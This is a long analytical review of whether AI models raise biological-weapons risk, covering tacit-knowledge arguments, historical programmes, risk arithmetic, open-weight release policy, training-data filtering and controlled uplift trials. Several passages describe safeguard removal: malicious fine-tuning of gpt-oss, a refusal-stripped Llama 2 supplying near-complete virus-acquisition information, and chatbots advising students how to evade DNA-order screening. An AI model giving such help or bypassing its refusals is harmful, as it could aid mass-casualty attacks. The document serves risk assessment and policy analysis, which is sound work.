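Even a person skilled at laboratory work would face other obstacles. Materials and equipment are often easy to buy, as Lentzos and colleagues acknowledge, but the buyer may not be able to use them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from nuclear weapons. When Libya and Iraq obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, Western governments assumed that enrichment would follow. Inspectors later found the machines still in their delivery crates, because nobody there could operate them or make the missing parts.

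Controls on equipment sales can increase the skill a secret programme needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*) that such a programme has to collect equipment from many sources, and the pieces may not fit together. Its staff then have to do new experiments to make the equipment work, which exposes gaps in their knowledge.

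Testing is an obstacle because an idea on paper may not work. When researchers reported that a drug-design program had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that they hadn't made any of them. Drug companies lose promising compounds at every stage of development, sometimes after years of work. Delivering a biological agent as a weapon then requires a different set of skills. The American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed at intermediate stages, and both sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't solve.

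Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that secrecy restricts the exchange of knowledge that a bioweapons programme needs to succeed. Managers split up the work so that no one can betray all of it, but then a scientist with a problem doesn't know which colleague has already solved it. Managers also promote people for loyalty. In South Africa's programme, a dentist with no background in biology ran a facility because the head of the programme trusted him. A lone attacker doesn't have to worry about betrayal by colleagues, but has no colleagues to ask for help.

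Finally, as Amodei accepts, few people have both the skill and the wish to use it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Olvera adds in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that AI makes bombings as well as biological attacks easier to plan, so it gives a violent person little reason to switch weapons. This only partly answers Amodei, who worries about the rare person who would choose a biological weapon anyway.

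### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet bioweapons programme provides something close to a natural experiment on whether written instructions are enough to produce a weapon. Scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and assigned its production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the plant received about 400 pages of documents and a sample of the agent. Its staff tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work with them, but adapting the process to the plant and its surroundings still took three more years. The resulting weapon differed from the one designed in Russia. When the programme moved production of a smallpox weapon to another site, the staff there also needed the designers in person.

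Civilian experts did not learn weapons work quickly either. One Soviet facility started in the 1970s with excellent virologists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Former American weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Some of them first assured her that a terrorist could easily do it. When she asked one to talk her through the stages, he kept adding things the terrorist would have to know, and eventually admitted that it wasn't so simple.

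Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, is the main example outside government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with cult members by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Aum had millions of dollars and built large facilities. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practical experience with the kind of organism the cult chose. Between 1990 and 1993, Aum released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo several times, apparently without hurting anyone. Its leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

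Bleek thinks that Aum probably failed at the first stage, obtaining a dangerous agent, and would very likely have failed at later ones too. He blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. Aum had a short attention span and followed its leader's whims. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, members feared a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on the cult's lack of the right expertise. The disagreement matters because a later group could avoid Aum's carelessness much more easily than it could avoid the need for skill.

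These cases are strong evidence that money and documents are not enough, but weaker evidence about a person with a modern AI model, because that person can ask it questions. The plant at Stepnogorsk had 400 pages of documents, but made progress only once it had visitors who could answer questions. A model that discusses what went wrong is somewhat like those visitors, though it can't do the physical work and has no memory of doing the same job elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the Soviet record how much the visitors helped by talking and how much by demonstrating.

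The Soviet plant was also trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder in some ways than what a small group would attempt. In Aum's case, a competent adviser could have caught some of the mistakes from a description alone, if the members had been willing to listen. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge or something else is the barrier. The small number of cases limits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can infer from the failures, and it leaves people who fear AI-assisted attacks with no successes to point to.

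### Multiplying the chances

Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding the right information, a 0.2 chance of getting the materials, a 0.02 chance of doing the laboratory work and a 0.1 chance of delivering the weapon. If each figure is the chance of completing that step after completing the earlier ones, the overall chance is their product, 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

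| | Information | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Much better laboratory work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Some help with every step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.0016 |

As in the earlier example of planning advice, perfecting an easy step adds little. Perfecting the information step doubles the overall chance here, while raising laboratory success from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies it by ten. In general, improving a step that has a chance *p* of success can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, which is 2 for information and 50 for laboratory work. People who make the objection believe that a text model mainly improves the information step.

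But this conclusion holds only if the model helps with just one step. In the last row of the table, the model doubles the chance of laboratory success to only 0.04 and makes smaller relative improvements to the other steps, yet the overall chance still rises about eightfold. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of test questions on dangerous knowledge, defends testing for knowledge partly on the ground that some knowledge also helps people overcome obstacles of supply and equipment.

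Multiplication can also give the wrong answer when the steps are linked. Suppose the figures for laboratory work and delivery are averages over all would-be attackers, and that one attacker in fifty is highly competent, always succeeds in the laboratory and delivers the weapon half the time, while the others always fail in the laboratory. Average laboratory success is then 0.02, as before, and average delivery skill can still be 0.1. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.002, but the true chance of passing both steps is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, which is five times as high. The product of the averages is too low because the attackers who succeed in the laboratory are better than average at delivery.

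Links can also lower the chance of success. Each additional order and month of work gives the police more to notice, so an attacker who gets further may face a greater risk of arrest.

Failed attackers may try again, as Aum did. With a 0.02 chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts at the laboratory step would give about an 18% chance of at least one success. But an unskilled person's attempts aren't independent, because someone who doesn't know why the first failed is likely to repeat the mistake. A model that diagnoses failures could therefore matter a lot, by helping the attacker learn from each one. Righetti estimates that most people who start such a project would give up within a year, which limits this effect.

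Experts have multiplied real estimates too, and their widely different results show how fragile the method is. Olvera reports two attempts to estimate how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic code of viruses. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, began with about 100,000 academic biologists and ended with 6,000 to 10,000, before adding people in industry. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network, began with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten knew how to do a particular difficult step, that one in ten laboratories had the equipment, and that one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. Those assumptions left him with 40 to 70 people.

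Montague's first two cuts probably overlap, because people who know how to do a specialised step are likely to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, the second cut would remove nobody and his answer would be 400 to 700. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreements about how hard the step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night, which better arithmetic can't settle.

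### Whether a model can put skill into words

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), challenges the objection most directly. They argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and may therefore create a false sense of security. Their June version says that assessments "mistakenly assume" that a weapons project requires such knowledge.

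They count knowledge as tacit only as long as nobody can easily put it into words. They then divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a model can give guidance on each. They report that three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus from commercially made DNA. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

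Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who made a large bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training. He learned from the internet, kept notes, and dealt with one unexpected problem after another. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of growing animal viruses. If they are right, a determined beginner can acquire difficult practical skills without a teacher.

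One weakness of the example is that Breivik worked with chemicals, while the objection is about living organisms. Bleek finds that specialised tacit knowledge matters more for biological weapons than for chemical ones, and Aum killed with a chemical after failing with biological weapons. Breivik's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, as Bleek notes, but no evidence has emerged that he had the means to make one. Another weakness is that Breivik succeeded without AI, so his case supports the claim that the information was already available, even though it counts against the claim that beginners can't learn the skills.

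The conversations with the models are also limited evidence, because they don't show that a beginner could carry out the instructions. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues describe, most novices failed even with a model.

Amodei gives a more modest reply, that models not only recite facts but also troubleshoot. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems can troubleshoot over video and audio in real time, and can supply some of the practical expertise that people usually build up in a laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that this might be possible because a model can hold many scattered facts that people can hold in their heads only after years of experience connecting them. He suggested that this may be why people call such knowledge tacit.

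Some evidence from outside biology supports this. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, put the unstated knowledge behind them into words, and help pass it on to novices. That knowledge is closer to the judgment needed to diagnose a failed experiment than to the manual skill of handling a pipette. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit skill in biology itself, but its participants did all their tasks on a computer.

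Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Georgetown article argues that these arguments define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has yet written down. It also includes knowledge that can't be written down. Some of this is personal. A technician may do something essential without being aware of it, and a trainee may pick it up over months of working alongside them without either noticing. Some is spread across a team, with each member knowing only part of it. Some lies in an organisation's habits, such as how one group hands work over to the next.

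*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a related argument by Collins and Thorne about science in general. They hold that scientists judge which papers to take seriously by drawing on conversations within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models currently can't access those conversations.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) illustrates the problem of defining tacit knowledge. To measure it, the company used multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. All the models tested scored above 63%, the company's benchmark for a strong individual expert with a doctorate. But an answer that fits into a multiple-choice question is knowledge that someone can state, so the test can measure how much rarely written knowledge a model has but not skill that can't be written down.

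Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that beginners could use even the knowledge that can be written down. AI-generated protocols may contain serious errors that someone without training wouldn't recognise, and even correct instructions would need adjusting to local conditions. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes and get better at asking users what they see, but her point about bodily skill doesn't depend on the quality of the model's answers.

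Both sides could accept that some practical knowledge can't be put into words. They disagree about how much of it an attacker needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that all the forms of practical knowledge are necessary to repeat past work, and her evidence is good for a large weapons programme. It is less clear that a small group copying one known procedure needs an organisational culture. Brent and McKelvey are too quick to conclude that because words can describe every task, a reader could perform them.

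### How long the obstacle will last

Machines may eventually take over much of the skilled handwork. The sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could one day make expertise much easier to transfer. For now, she writes, companies build automated systems for particular tasks, and experts must reconfigure them for each new one. Sundaram, of the University of Cambridge, thinks a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough to make a usable weapon, but says interactive teaching and automation could erode the barrier.

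Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful, because new tools bring problems of their own. She cites a former student's finding that even the machine biologists use every day to copy DNA automates only the temperature changes, and people still have to sort out what goes wrong. She doesn't rule out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but she wants researchers to study who is using a tool, and in what setting, before they estimate what it adds.

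A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so it is relying on this obstacle to last for as long as people use the model.

### People who already have the skill

A researcher who uses AI in bioengineering took a middle position in War on the Rocks in October 2026. The article criticises both people who expect AI to invent an unstoppable virus and biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, whose dismissiveness the author thinks encourages complacency. For now, any route to releasing an AI-designed virus requires a trained technician. But tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills, and many laboratories have the facilities.

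The author produced a live virus in a few weeks as a 19-year-old laboratory intern, which counts against the view that every such task takes years of apprenticeship. It counts less against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position, because the intern worked in an established laboratory and a live virus is several steps short of a weapon.

AI can also save skilled people a lot of work. The author writes that about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and that about half did in 2025 with newer AI tools. A small team can now make progress that used to be out of its reach. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about beginners.

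The invented figures show why the attacker's training matters. Suppose a trained person has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, instead of the beginner's 0.02, and the other chances stay the same. The overall chance is then 0.005, and perfect information still doubles it, to 0.01, but the increase is 25 times as large as the beginner's. Trained people are far rarer than untrained ones and may need less help with information, so the total risk could still be small. But a developer can't dismiss that risk by showing that beginners fail.

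The War on the Rocks author still doesn't support withholding chatbots. Specialised biology models matter most for designing viruses, and they cost far less to build than the leading chatbots and their development is harder to slow down. The author therefore expects restraint with the leading chatbots to protect much less against biological threats than against cyber attacks, and would rather governments screened orders for synthetic DNA and prepared for outbreaks of known viruses.

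## The view that only the added risk should count

Withholding a model that would help someone build a weapon protects people only if that person can't get the same help elsewhere. Many academics and developers of open-weight models therefore argue that a misuse scenario justifies withholding a model only if the model makes the scenario more likely than existing models, search engines and textbooks already do. If a free model from last year explains a dangerous technique as well as a new one does, they see no point in withholding the new one.

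People can hold this view whatever they think about tacit knowledge. Even someone who believes attackers mainly lack written advice has little reason to withhold advice that anyone can already download.

### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a six-step method for assessing how much open-weight models increase the danger from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models, older technologies or another relevant baseline. The paper tries the method on two kinds of misuse. Many of its 25 authors are academics, and some work for companies that develop or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

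| Step | Finding flaws in software to attack | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
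| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and detect attacks | Difficult, though platforms can act against models adapted for this purpose |
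| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second, so the method doesn't always favour release. They published their conclusion about software in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is harder to believe after AI models carried out break-ins during developers' own tests in 2026.

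Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One study of biological risk, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was available on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues claim only that the incomplete studies failed to show an added risk, not that they were wrong. This leaves open whether critics should have to prove that a release adds risk or the developer should have to prove that it doesn't. Under the first rule, a developer may publish weights whenever the research is poor, while under the second, poor research is a reason to wait.

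The added risk can also depend on what a model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, repeats the advice to compare open models with closed models or with earlier technologies. A new open-weight model that is as capable as an existing closed one adds no new ability, but it may be the first model with that ability that an attacker can use unobserved. How much this matters depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

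They also acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Defenders get the model too

Many misuse scenarios assume that a terrorist has the new model while everyone else has only older technology. If a developer publishes the weights, police forces, software companies and firms that make DNA to order can use the model as well. A DNA supplier could use its own copy to check whether an order looks like an attempt to obtain a pathogen. It might need a version without refusals, because a model that won't discuss weapons is bad at identifying suspicious orders.

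How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so a developer could give such companies early access and then publish the weights. It takes much longer to set up screening of DNA orders everywhere, set up monitoring for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment.

Even for computer attacks, researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and colleagues think defenders benefit more because they have better access to their own systems and can use AI to analyse signs of an attack quickly. Zhang is less confident, because defenders have to guard against every method while an attacker needs only one that works, and because AI tools are not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust them with the systems most likely to be attacked. An early poll of experts suggested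 that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term.

A developer can equip defenders without publishing the weights, by giving them, but not attackers, access to a closed model. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that defenders can adapt an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and depend less on a few companies. The case for publishing therefore rests on these advantages and on reaching the many defenders whom a company would never select as partners.

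### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Because the company could do little about misuse after release, it gave added risk more weight than in its earlier releases. It also tested a harmful version of the model, since a determined attacker would start by removing the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made this version using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

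The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to search the web and answer difficult biology questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. To train it for computer attacks, they gave it 264 practice puzzles from hacking competitions.

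The comparison models were three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

In biology, the harmful gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. It generally scored as high as or higher than the other open-weight models, but clearly beat them on only one of the four, a new test of troubleshooting. On four further tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The training barely improved its hacking, where it never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated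 network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In a later summary, Zhang mentions only that the model could add new biological capabilities, which makes the result sound more alarming than it does in the original.

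The study's researchers didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what the rivals could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they had limited training data and simple software tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about added risk than the comparison with the open-weight models, because OpenAI still controlled access to o3 and an attacker could not rely on getting its full help. The o3 comparison is better evidence that gpt-oss was below an absolute limit, because OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI therefore had two reasons to publish gpt-oss, its small added risk and its tolerable total level of ability.

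### Reflection's Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies more heavily on added risk. Reflection published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026 and rated the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, computer attacks and loss of control. The company defines Limited as meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models.

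For biological weapons, Reflection compared Beam with twelve open models: Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss-120b, Inkling 1T, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Four of the tests measured knowledge.

| Test | Beam's score | Score used to represent human experts | Beam's rank among 13 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
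| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Beam came first on the pathogen test by only 0.3 percentage points. It came eleventh on two practical tasks that involved designing DNA sequences on a computer. These results support Reflection's claim that Beam falls within the range of existing models. They also show how capable those models have become, because all 13 models beat the expert score on the pathogen test.

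Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours, with no help except the model, to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus in a laboratory. A specialist then checked the plans against 14 weighted requirements.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
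| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |

One person scored 56 with Kimi K3, about 85% of that group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1, so most of the difference between the models comes from that one person. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. The trial included no laboratory work, so it can't show whether anyone could have obtained the materials, carried out a plan or fixed what went wrong. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

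Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group working with only a search engine. The zeros do show that most untrained people made no progress in five hours with either model. But the one person who scored 56 should matter to a developer worried about rare attackers. If that result was more than luck, it suggests that Kimi K3 occasionally helps a novice a great deal. On the added-risk view, this makes publishing Beam easier to justify, because an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead.

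The tests also reveal less about worst-case misuse than OpenAI's did. Reflection ran each model with its recommended settings, and its biological assessment describes no equivalent of malicious fine-tuning. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests on one test, the second-best result of the 13, but users can remove such refusals with further training. The Limited rating for biological weapons also depends partly on the argument that real-world barriers, such as attackers' lack of skill and materials, limit misuse.

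### Many small steps

Critics of the added-risk view object that small increases can accumulate. If each developer compares its model with the last one, the total risk may become large without anyone having judged it acceptable. An earlier invented example assumed that five groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million people. If twenty models came out in turn, and each raised an attacker's chances by a relative 5% over the one before, each group's chance would rise to about 0.27%.

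| Models released | Chance of success per group | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100% | None | None | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.105% | 5% | 5% | 52,500 |
| 5 | 0.128% | 5% | 28% | 63,800 |
| 10 | 0.163% | 5% | 63% | 81,400 |
| 20 | 0.265% | 5% | 165% | 132,700 |

Each developer could truthfully report a 5% increase, yet together they would have added more than 80,000 expected deaths a year. In practice, they might not notice even a 5% increase. Wallace and colleagues say that the margin of error on some of their tests is several percentage points, so each model in a series could score slightly higher than the last yet look no different from it.

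Comparing test scores can also miss an increase in risk that doesn't come from greater ability. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many similar models. If more people can afford to run a model, more people can misuse it, even if it is no more capable than existing models.

The baseline has moved in this way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then used gpt-oss-120b as one of three baselines for a new programming model, and Reflection used it as one of twelve for Beam. Neither comparison shows that risk increased. Meta found that its model performed no better than the others in biology and chemistry, and such a model doesn't raise the baseline. The criticism applies to models that are slightly better than the rest, as gpt-oss was on some biology tests.

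An individual developer can still make a good case for the added-risk view, which correctly describes what that developer can achieve alone. In the example, withholding the twentieth model would prevent about 6,300 deaths a year, because the other nineteen would remain available. The view works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because every developer takes the others' releases as given when deciding on its own.

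### Fixed baselines and limits on total risk

One solution is for developers to compare every new model with the tools available on the same agreed date, and to report the fourth column of the table as well as the third. This makes the accumulated increase visible, but the baseline becomes less useful as the world changes. A model that would have been dangerous in 2023 may be less dangerous once DNA suppliers screen their orders, and withholding it achieves little if people already have ten others like it.

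Another solution is to limit the total risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves say developers of open models should consider absolute as well as added risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump. In the example, a rule keeping the total increase below 50% would permit eight models and forbid the ninth. The ninth developer could reasonably complain that its model adds no more risk than the others did. And if a developer elsewhere ignored the rule and published an equivalent model, withholding the ninth would no longer protect anyone. A limit on total risk therefore needs a law or an agreement between developers. American and European officials have already used the idea of added risk in their policies.

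Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, use added risk to decide how much testing a model needs, but suspend the release of any model that crosses certain absolute "red lines". They think the thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower than those for closed ones. They also want developers to review regularly whether accumulated improvements in models should change the threshold. A society with better defences could accept more capable models, so the right threshold may rise as well as fall.

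For risks in between, they recommend a gradual release. Their example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. This gives defenders time to prepare, but the baseline still moves. Reflection later compared Beam to several models, including GLM-5.3.

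### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer may be able to avoid part of the dilemma by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if its developer removed the dangerous material from the data before training.

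The researchers first searched the training text for terms associated with hazardous biology and set aside any document that contained at least two of them. In one version, they discarded all of these documents, which removed between 8% and 10% of the collection. In another, a small AI model checked some of the documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text.

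The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from papers on the hazardous topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

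But an attacker doesn't always need the model to have learned the information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could use the passage to answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They suggest that a model that needs the text supplied may not help much, since a person who can find the right text can also read it. This argument is weaker if the model can explain the text and troubleshoot the work.

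The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions about stand-in topics. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a serious attacker could train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the harmless dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology text OpenAI hadn't halved. The two results don't contradict each other, because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing its hazardous parts, but they suggest that light filtering achieves little. For Beam, Reflection removed personal data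 and sexual content, and left filtering aimed at particular harms for future models.

Filtering also protects the public only to the extent that other models are filtered. An attacker who can download an equally capable model with the hazardous knowledge intact will use that one instead. Filtering is therefore most useful when a developer's model is ahead of all other open models, because nobody can yet get the missing knowledge from an equally capable one.

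## What trials and recorded misuse show about the help a model gives

A developer can measure how much its model helps only by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have just the internet. The first studies of AI and biological weapons did not make this comparison. Later researchers ran controlled trials, first testing participants' written plans and then their laboratory work. Developers have also begun to publish what they see real users attempting.

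### Demonstrations without a comparison group

In 2023 a class of MIT students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic (Soice et al., *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, 2023). The chatbots named candidate pathogens, pointed the students to laboratory methods, and suggested how to avoid the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

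Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon later that year, which they report in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023). Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version usually refused. The researchers had fine-tuned the other version to stop refusing, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain a dangerous virus.

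The hackathon is good evidence that refusals in an open-weight model are easy to remove. But neither exercise measured uplift, because nobody attempted the same task with a search engine. We therefore don't know how much of the information the participants could have found by ordinary browsing.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in November 2023, made this criticism at length. Its pseudonymous author complained that proposals to restrict open-weight models cited such papers as if they had shown an added danger. One of the hackathon paper's authors replied that a control group with a search engine would have made the study more rigorous, but that the team had discussed one and decided against it. The critic was right that the papers had not shown an added danger. It was still unclear whether chatbots helped, and only a controlled trial could answer that.

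### Trials of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first such trials, run by RAND. The researchers divided 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, into small teams and asked each team to plan a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had such serious flaws that they would almost certainly have failed. Some participants struggled with refusals, so the trial partly measured how well the chatbots' safeguards worked.

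OpenAI avoided that problem in its own 2024 trial by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave half of each group the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, and scored their answers to questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Both biologists and students did a little better with the model, and the biologists gained more, but again these gains could have been due to chance.

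*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review from December 2024, based its reassuring conclusion on this early evidence. It also described the studies as immature and often speculative, which is a reason to be cautious about both the small effects and the alarming claims.

Later trials found larger differences. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude Opus 4. People with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic then ran planning trials with trained biologists, who also did clearly better with its newer models.

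| Trial | Participants | Model | Result compared with the internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | 36 novices, students and experts | Two early chatbots | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates | GPT-4 | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
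| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 | 63% against 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Claude Opus 4.5 | Score 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Models available in early 2026 | 0.64 against 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the marking and the participants' training all changed. The ratios also depend on how well people do without a model. The trained biologists tested in 2026 scored 0.37 without help, so even a perfect score would have been only 2.7 times as high. Still, differences in marking alone can't easily explain the change from no detectable effect with GPT-4 to large effects with the models of 2025 and 2026. Reflection's small trial of Beam can't be included in the comparison because it had no internet-only group.

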